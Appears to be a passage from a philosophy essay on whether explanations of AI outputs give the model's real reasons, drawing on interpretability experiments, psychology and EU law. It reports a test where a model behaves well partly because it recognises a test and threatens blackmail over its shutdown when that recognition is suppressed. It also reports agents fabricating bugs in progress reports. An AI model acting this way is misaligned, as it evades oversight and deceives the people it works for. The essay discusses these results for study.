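Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate step in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. To work, swapping the intermediate step had to happen earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number, and that the swap doesn't work just because the "ant" direction contains a bit of "6".

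To address the problem of deviant causal chains, they also tested the route by which the intermediate representation affected the answer. Across 90 prompts, swapping the part of the representation inside the J-space redirected the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its normal value, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's influence had passed through the J-space. This rules out some of the wrong routes, but it doesn't show that the route is the right one in the philosophers' sense.

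In these cases the states that a model can put into words are also states that its conclusions depend on. If Sonnet 4.5 explained its answer by saying that spiders spin webs and have eight legs, the explanation would probably be true. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21, 42 and 49 become prominent in its J-space at successively later layers, and further interventions confirmed that the model uses them at those depths. An explanation that listed these three steps would be faithful. But an explanation can list the right steps and still be wrong about how the model carried them out. If Opus 4.5 added that it had got 21 by adding the ones and carrying, that might well be false, as it was for 36 + 59.

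The reasoning a model writes down can also help produce its answer. The researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output, and gave it school mathematics problems. Its scores fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. A plausible explanation is that the model read intermediate results from its written steps when it could no longer hold them internally. In that case, the written steps are among the causes of the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

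These results also show how much an honest-looking explanation could leave out. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never blackmails the executive, and if asked why, it would probably say that blackmail is wrong. But Anthropic found "fake" and "fictional" in its J-space while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related directions, the model did threaten blackmail in some runs. So it seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised a test.

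The lens can only find concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single word or word-piece, and it outputs a ranked list that omits any relations between those concepts. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Likewise, finding "irregular" and "malignant" together would not show that the model takes the first to support the second, which is what a doxastic account of basing requires. Also, most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

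### One fact, two representations

Another experiment raises a difficulty that the three accounts of basing don't anticipate. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence they had inserted. The results were much the same across eight passages.

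If someone asked the model why it had continued in Spanish, it would presumably answer that the passage was in Spanish. This is true, and the model must have represented that fact somehow to write the continuation. But the model uses one representation to name the language and another to continue the passage. The two representations usually agree because the passage causes both. After the swap they disagree, and the model would write Spanish while giving the wrong reason for it.

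The length of a line of text gives a similar result. Language models track it to determine when to start a new line. While Sonnet 4.5 was doing this, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of one line, numbers did appear in the J-space. The model answered 46, and swapping the numbers changed its answer to 65.

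Whether the explanation "because the passage is in Spanish" is faithful depends on what a reason is. If the reason is the fact that the passage is in Spanish, the explanation is faithful, since both representations stand for that fact. If the reason is a particular internal state, the explanation is unfaithful, since it comes from a different state than the answer did. We usually treat people's reasons in the first way. A cyclist who says she leaned left because the road curved left is right about her reason, even if the part of her brain that steers isn't the part that produces her speech. But her explanation is trustworthy only to the extent that the two parts agree.

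### People also make up reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation rely on common theories about why someone would choose a thing. In support, they pointed out that outsiders who only hear about an experiment tend to suggest the same causes as the participants.

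In studies of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a participant the photograph she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, in some cases by mentioning a detail that only the rejected face had.

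Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare choice blindness with Claude's false account of its addition. They suggest that the model, like people, may be unable to report much of what it does, though they say this isn't yet sufficiently documented. The two cases look alike in one important way, since both speakers fill the gap with a standard explanation, which people learn from those around them and a language model learns from its training text.

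The comparison also covers accurate explanations. Dehaene and Naccache note that people can genuinely introspect, but mainly on slow, step-by-step calculations. Someone can report that she doubled 21 and then added 7, but not how she remembered that twice 21 is 42. The intermediate results in Opus 4.5's J-space suggest a similar division.

Lindsey's 2025 study gave a model a test resembling the choice-blindness experiments, and the model did rather better than the people had. The researchers put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When they had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal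 states and not only on the text. The participants with the switched photographs could in principle have relied on their memory of choosing, but they mostly went by the photograph in their hands.

The parallel doesn't settle whether models have reasons. We conclude from the stockings experiment that people sometimes misreport their reasons, not that they never have any, because we have other grounds for thinking they have reasons, such as the way they deliberate and change their minds. Experiments in which a model makes up an explanation are equally compatible with the model having reasons that it misreports and with its having none.

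### Judging a justification by its content

On one view, much of this research is irrelevant to justification. A proof is just as good however the mathematician thought of it, even if the theorem came to her in a dream and she found the proof afterwards. Likewise, "because the border is irregular" is a good justification for diagnosing a mole as melanoma if the border is irregular, irregular borders are a sign of melanoma, and nothing else about the mole cancels that evidence.

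Sellars's distinction between describing a state and placing it in the space of reasons gives this view some support. In *Locating the Space of Reasons*, Church (2006) illustrates the distinction with the utterance "This is green". We can describe it as a series of sounds caused by changes in the speaker's body, or as an expression of knowledge that the speaker could be asked to defend. Similarly, we can describe the model's explanation as the output of certain activations, or as a claim that supports another claim. The J-lens contributes only to the first description. Dermatologists would have to judge whether the claim supports the verdict.

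This view is right about what makes a justification sound, and it explains why the schoolbook account of 36 + 59 justifies the answer 95 even though it misdescribes how the model found it. The view works best when the reader can check every step. A patient usually can't, and she may take the model's ability to give a justification as a sign that its verdict is correct. How good a sign this is depends on the mechanism. Suppose a model can produce a plausible justification for 98% of its correct verdicts and 95% of its incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so hearing a plausible justification barely changes the odds that the verdict is correct. If the model's verdicts depended on the considerations it mentions, it would more often fail to produce a plausible justification when the verdict was wrong.

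The view doesn't turn representations into reasons either. On this view, the irregular border justifies "malignant", and the model's representation of the border plays no part in the assessment, like the rest of the mechanism. Church offers an argument that could help someone who wants to include the representation. McDowell sharply separates the space of reasons from the realm of causal law, and she thinks this can't be right for the things we perceive. When someone sees a flame growing, its growth gives her a reason for a belief, and it also depends on heat and oxygen according to laws. If one fact can belong to both realms, then being part of a causal process doesn't exclude a representation from the space of reasons. But this only removes an objection to counting representations as reasons. Church's flame is something the perceiver sees, whereas a representation in the J-space is a state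 the model uses to keep track of the mole.

### Brandom on giving reasons

Robert Brandom also gives the mechanism a small role, but for a different reason. He thinks that someone who makes a claim changes her standing with other people. She undertakes a commitment, and others may ask whether she is entitled to it. They keep score by tracking what she has committed herself to, including consequences she hasn't noticed. If two of her commitments are incompatible, she can't be entitled to both, and she has to withdraw or revise something.

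For Brandom, the meaning of a claim is its role in this practice: what follows from it, what would entitle someone to it, and what it rules out. These depend on what else the speaker accepts. For example, "It's red" supports "It's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but "It's unripe" if it is a blackberry. A reason for a claim is another claim that can entitle the speaker to it in the circumstances.

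In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) applies this standard to one conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read the answer as four commitments: that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies; that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort"; that they also carry risks, such as dependency and loss of privacy; and that regulation is therefore appropriate but a ban would be disproportionate.

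He then challenged the answer in two ways. He first asked the model to reconsider it in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model agreed that these were serious concerns that strengthened the case for regulation, but it kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, the appeal to free choice can't support the conclusion as it did before. The model didn't revise that appeal or explain why regulation is the right response to exploitation.

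Next he asked it to assume that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model wrote that this was in "significant tension" with its earlier claims and that a ban would become easier to defend if the harm was severe and widespread. But it never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that it was better at describing what a revision would involve than at making one. He treats explanations like these as tools people use in their own reasoning, and holds that the model is not yet a clear participant.

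The second test is less telling than Muhammad suggests. The studies were hypothetical, and someone who is asked to suppose that a drug is harmful doesn't commit herself to the claim that it is. "If the data showed this, I would have to reconsider" is a careful answer to such a question. Muhammad replies that he objects to the caution only because it lets the model avoid a commitment that would defeat its earlier claim. That complaint would be fair if he had presented the model with real studies. The claims could also both be true, because companions could comfort some users while making most of them worse off. The first test is better, because the model accepted the new descriptions as its own but didn't change its argument from free choice.

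Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have answered the same way. He replies that a person who hedges is still part of a practice in which others can remind her of what she said and hold her to her revision from then on, whereas nothing binds the model to its earlier answers. This argument is stronger than the case study, and it doesn't depend on how the model performed in three exchanges. Dehaene and Naccache likewise count the lack of a lasting memory of past episodes among the main differences between Claude and a human. A developer could supply such a memory by storing old conversations and showing them to the model. On Brandom's view, it would then also matter whether anyone had the standing to hold the model to what it had said, and what would follow if it didn't comply.

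Gurnee and colleagues report an experiment in which stating principles did affect what a model did later. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections based on a set of ethical principles, but didn't train it on the tasks themselves. They then gave it 27 situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty, on a scale from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the average to 0.22, but left the untrained model at 0.25. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing such directions raised it only to 0.23.

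So the same representations can come to shape both what a model tends to say about its conduct and the conduct itself. This resembles the self-regulation that Peters finds in people and thinks explainable AI lacks. But the engineers produced it by changing the model's weights. Unlike Peters's judge, Haiku 4.5 did not hold itself to anything it had said.

A reason is a claim that someone can make, defend and withdraw. Nobody can do these things with a pattern of activation, so a model's representations would not be its reasons even if the model met Brandom's standard in full. Brandom also says that an individual's states can't get the right kind of inferential structure from that individual's moves alone, because this takes a community that keeps score. On that view, the swap from "spider" to "ant" can't show that the model reasons from a premise, however reliably the number of legs changes,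 though it can show something about how a participant might be built. A model that withdrew the claim about comfort would need a lasting change in its activations, weights or stored text to keep the claim out of its later arguments.

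## How should explanations of these systems be worded?

A hospital that uses the lesion model has to explain a "malignant" result even though philosophers don't yet agree about reasons. It could write that a certain direction was active, that the model responded to an irregular border, or that the model judged the mole malignant because of its border. Each successive explanation makes a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

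### Causes and mechanisms

Causal vocabulary is the most cautious, and Graff prefers it for the outputs of explainable AI. A researcher can say that removing the border direction changes the output without saying what the direction stands for or how the rest of the network uses it.

A mechanistic explanation adds the system's parts and how they work together. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes a procedure that biologists and neuroscientists also use. Researchers break a task into smaller operations (decomposition), find the components that carry them out (localisation), and may then combine the results in a model of the whole (recomposition). With the lesion model, they might divide the task into finding the mole's outline, measuring how ragged it is and adjusting the score. Rabiza thinks single neurons are often the wrong components to look for, because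 examining a neuron alone doesn't reveal what it contributes. If no component measures raggedness, this explanation of the lesion model is false, even if removing the border direction changes the output.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers need this kind of explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label in the image shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which explains the mistake and helps predict others like it.

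Neither vocabulary implies that the model has reasons. A component can have a function in a network, as a valve does in an engine. But researchers who use the mechanistic vocabulary often also say that a component "represents" or "detects" something, which is already a claim about content.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez thinks we should avoid even the word "explanation", because a scientific explanation has to be true and a simplified model of a network is always partly false of it. He prefers "understandable AI", and would judge people's understanding by how successfully they use the system. His objection to "explanation" is fair for tools like LIME, but it doesn't apply to a report of an intervention, which can be entirely true. Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, since many different sets of weights would predict equally well. That seems wrong, because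 engineers can read the weights of any network they have on their own computers.

### Beliefs and goals without a mind

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He argues that finding concepts in a network isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes that members of some group are often denied loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

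His long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second program would list a system's attitudes as they change. A log for the lesion model might record that it judged a mole's border to be irregular, with probability 0.9, and then judged the mole to be malignant, with probability 0.7. "Reason logging" would add a link from the earlier judgement to the later one if the earlier one played a substantial role in forming it. "Mechanism logging" would add the internal states responsible, such as the border direction.

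Chalmers avoids arguing about whether AI systems have minds by introducing generalised propositional attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. Someone can then say that the lesion model judges the border to be irregular without implying that it thinks or is conscious.

This makes the vocabulary easier to use but makes "reason" mean less. A thermostat's log could contain a reason for switching on the boiler. In Plantinga's example, the man's belief that he sees Sylvia would be logged as a reason for his belief that his leg hurts. So reason logging has the same trouble with deviant causal chains as causal accounts of basing do.

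Chalmers acknowledges that current methods are far from producing such logs. One of the better results he discusses comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes to find activations that indicated which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed these activations as if the black tile on square e4 were white, the network made moves more appropriate to a white tile there. This is evidence that the network represents something like a proposition about e4.

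A less convincing method edits a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could do both. It is also unclear how to extend these methods from beliefs to goals.

Chalmers is a pluralist about explanation, meaning he thinks the same behaviour can have several good explanations. He says algorithmic explanations often predict better, while explanations in terms of attitudes are easier to understand and can cover many cases at once. Similarly, an engineer repairing the lesion model needs to know about activations, while a doctor wants to know about borders and rulers. But pluralism doesn't make every vocabulary correct. If the model has no beliefs, even in the generalised sense, "It believes that the border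 is irregular" is false even if the doctor finds it useful.

### Justifying an output without a motive

The hospital could also avoid describing the model at all. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by an automated decision should get a justification, which consists of normative reasons. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People can reasonably trust something without understanding how it works. Doctors still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain.
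2. An explanation of a decision should give the motivating reasons for it.
3. Tools like LIME can't do this for a complex network, because they only build a simpler model that happens to agree with it about one case.
4. A justification needs only normative reasons, and people can give these without looking inside the network.
5. So if a model is reliable and its decisions are justifiable, people can trust it even if nobody can explain it.

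They compare this with an appeal court, where the judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, not whether those reasons actually led to his decision. In their main example, an algorithm puts Tom, a young Black patient in good health, 57th in a queue of 100 people for a kidney. All 50 white patients are ahead of all 50 Black patients, although the white patients are older and in poor health. We could assess Tom's place without saying what the algorithm was trying to do, by considering how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether race should ever count.

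A correct verdict reached through a bad cue is a harder case for this view. In the invented clinic, 80 of the lesion model's "malignant" verdicts were correct, but all 80 depended on the ruler, which is a worthless cue there because nurses measure every mole. Without the ruler, the model would have put the probability of cancer at about 16% in each case and printed "benign".

For one of these 80 moles, a dermatologist may be able to justify "malignant" from its border, colour and recent growth. On Babic and colleagues' view, that verdict is then justified, which seems right. But the justification gives the next patient no reason to trust the model, because it doesn't mention the ruler. Babic and colleagues also require the model to be reliable. A careful test in this clinic would show that it isn't, but a test in the clinic where doctors measure only the moles that worry them would not reveal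 the problem.

Two of their examples suggest that they need more than reliability and normative reasons. They imagine an organ-allocation algorithm that is fair and transparent, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They say that anyone who learned this would stop trusting it. But some drivers of red sports cars would deserve a low place for medical reasons anyway, so normative reasons would support those decisions. We lose trust in the algorithm because we learn that the car affected the result. In a footnote, they also accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal. The trial judge's written reasons could be excellent even if he had taken a bribe.

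Babic and colleagues can reply that a justification may cover the process as well as the outcome. But justifying the lesion model's process requires finding out what its outputs depend on, which is a causal question. Their argument against LIME doesn't rule this out, because researchers can intervene on the network itself instead of building a simpler model. So their view works best if the hospital combines a justification of the verdict with a causal account of the model. The hospital can do this without saying that the model had a motivating reason.

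### A ladder of sentences

The sentences in this table make increasingly strong claims about the model. Each one needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for those above it.

| What someone might write | What would license it |
|---|---|
| "This direction was active, and removing it changes the output." | A record of the activation and an intervention on this photograph. Removing random directions of the same size should have much less effect. |
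| "A component that responds to irregular borders raised the score." | Tests on many images in which the border changes while rulers, hairs and colours stay the same. |
| "The model represented the border as irregular, and this contributed to the verdict." | Grounds in the model's training or use for saying that the component stands for irregular borders, so that responding to a hair is an error. |
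| "The model treated the irregular border as counting towards malignancy." | The representation raises the score systematically, and other information, such as a scar through the mole, can weaken or cancel its effect. |
| "The model judged that the border was irregular and that the mole was malignant." | Signs that the model connects irregularity with this mole's border, and that it uses the resulting state as a belief, not as a supposition or a goal. |
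| "The model judged it malignant because the border is irregular." | Evidence that the first judgement led to the second in the right way, plus whatever else the correct account of reasons requires. |

Suppose that removing the border direction lowers the malignancy score from 0.81 to 0.34, while removing any of ten random directions of the same size leaves it above 0.78. This is good evidence for the top sentence but doesn't support the next one, because the direction might respond to any dark edge, including a ruler's.

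Saying that the model *represented* the border as irregular also requires a view about content. Two researchers could agree about every experiment and still disagree about this claim, because one of them thinks that training gave the component the function of indicating malignancy, not irregular borders. Saying that the model *judged* the border to be irregular requires still more, and a classifier with one output gives researchers little opportunity to distinguish judging that a border is irregular from merely responding to it.

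People who accept the causal-evidential answer might be satisfied with the bottom sentence if the border representation had gained its influence through learning. A conceptualist would want the representation to recombine with others, and a thinker who could assess whether the border supports the verdict. A follower of Brandom would ask who could defend the claim about the border and withdraw it if necessary. So readers could disagree about whether the same experiments justify this sentence.

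The bottom sentence also implies that the border really is irregular, as does "detected an irregular border". If a hair misled the model, one should write "because it represented the border as irregular".

"The verdict is well supported, because the border is irregular" does not belong on the ladder, since it would be true even if the model had chosen its answer at random. But it closely resembles the bottom sentence, and a patient who reads only "Malignant, because the border is irregular" can't tell which of the two the hospital means.

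### How people read explanations

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions, which are often based on how humans think. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a picture of the system that later observations don't contradict.

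They illustrate this with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it classify a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it drove too fast, hit a bump it couldn't detect, and left the road. People tend to distinguish how the car represented the speed limit, what caused that representation (the debris and the sign), and what contributed to the crash without affecting the representation (the bump). If an explanation leaves one of these out, readers may guess it wrongly. For example, if a highlighted patch of a photograph includes both the edge of the mole and part of the ruler, a doctor may assume the model relied on whichever she would have used herself.

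Avoiding mental vocabulary reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 1944 experiment in which people attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. They also cite Ehsan and colleagues, who found in 2021 that both AI students and other people attributed human-like mental powers to AI systems on the basis of explanations, especially those in ordinary language. But people don't attribute every mental power. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that the human-like explanations people expected from robots mostly mentioned perceiving, wanting and thinking, and very rarely feeling or choosing.

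Explanations in words seem to raise trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people said they understood an AI system better and trusted it more when text written by a language model was added to its visual explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of a system that identifies fake reviews, people found explanations in language persuasive but often criticised explanations that highlighted words. One participant couldn't tell "what is a reason between all that highlight".

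These studies are about what people said. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. A patient might say she trusts the lesion model and still get a second opinion. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including its wrong ones. Clickable links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and inconsistencies in the explanations could also reduce it.

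Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems and paid them extra for judging correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

| Explanation shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Helped people understand how the AI reached its answer (share of responses) |
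|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| A case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the written reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of four or seven points could easily be due to chance. The two-sided explanation looks promising for the same task, though the evidence for it is also weak.

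The last column is more worrying, because people most often said that the one-sided case had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had produced that case. The case could contain good normative reasons for the answer, but it didn't record how the answering model had found it. People seem to have taken a justification for an explanation, as the patient might with her printed "because".

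None of these experiments isolates the effect of reason-like wording, since a sentence also gives people information that a highlighted patch doesn't. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes closer by varying both whether a model's reasoning is correct and how confident it sounds. Researchers could show one group of doctors "An irregular border raised the score" and another "The model judged it malignant because the border is irregular", then compare how many of the model's wrong verdicts each group accepts.

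### Expectations and disagreements

If a hospital tells a doctor that the model had a reason, she may expect it to behave like a colleague who had one. She may assume that, like her, it was trying to tell whether a mole is cancerous, when its developers may have trained it to predict which moles doctors would remove.

However, talk of reasons can help people settle disagreements with a program, as in Herbert's case. A causal account can do the same if it gives the role of each fact and the training target. The lesion model could come with a note such as "The irregular border raised the score by 0.47 and the ruler by 0.12. The developers trained this program on biopsy results." A doctor who knows that the nurses in her clinic measure every mole could then discount the ruler.

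"Counted towards" is a useful compromise where numbers would confuse people. It conveys the direction of an effect, and people already use the phrase about scoring sheets without thinking that the sheets have opinions. If the hospital also prints a case for and against the verdict, it should say who or what wrote that case and explain that the case is about the mole, not about how the model works.

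### What EU law requires

EU law doesn't appear to require a model's motivating reasons. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the data protection regulation entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The word "actually" excludes a plausible justification that doesn't match the process. Giving her a complicated formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December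 2027 for the kinds that Article 86 covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The right depends on a system's counting as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before then. It should eventually help people like Lucie and April, since credit scoring and recruitment are on the relevant list. Medical devices are on a different list, so the patient with the mole would probably have to rely on other laws.
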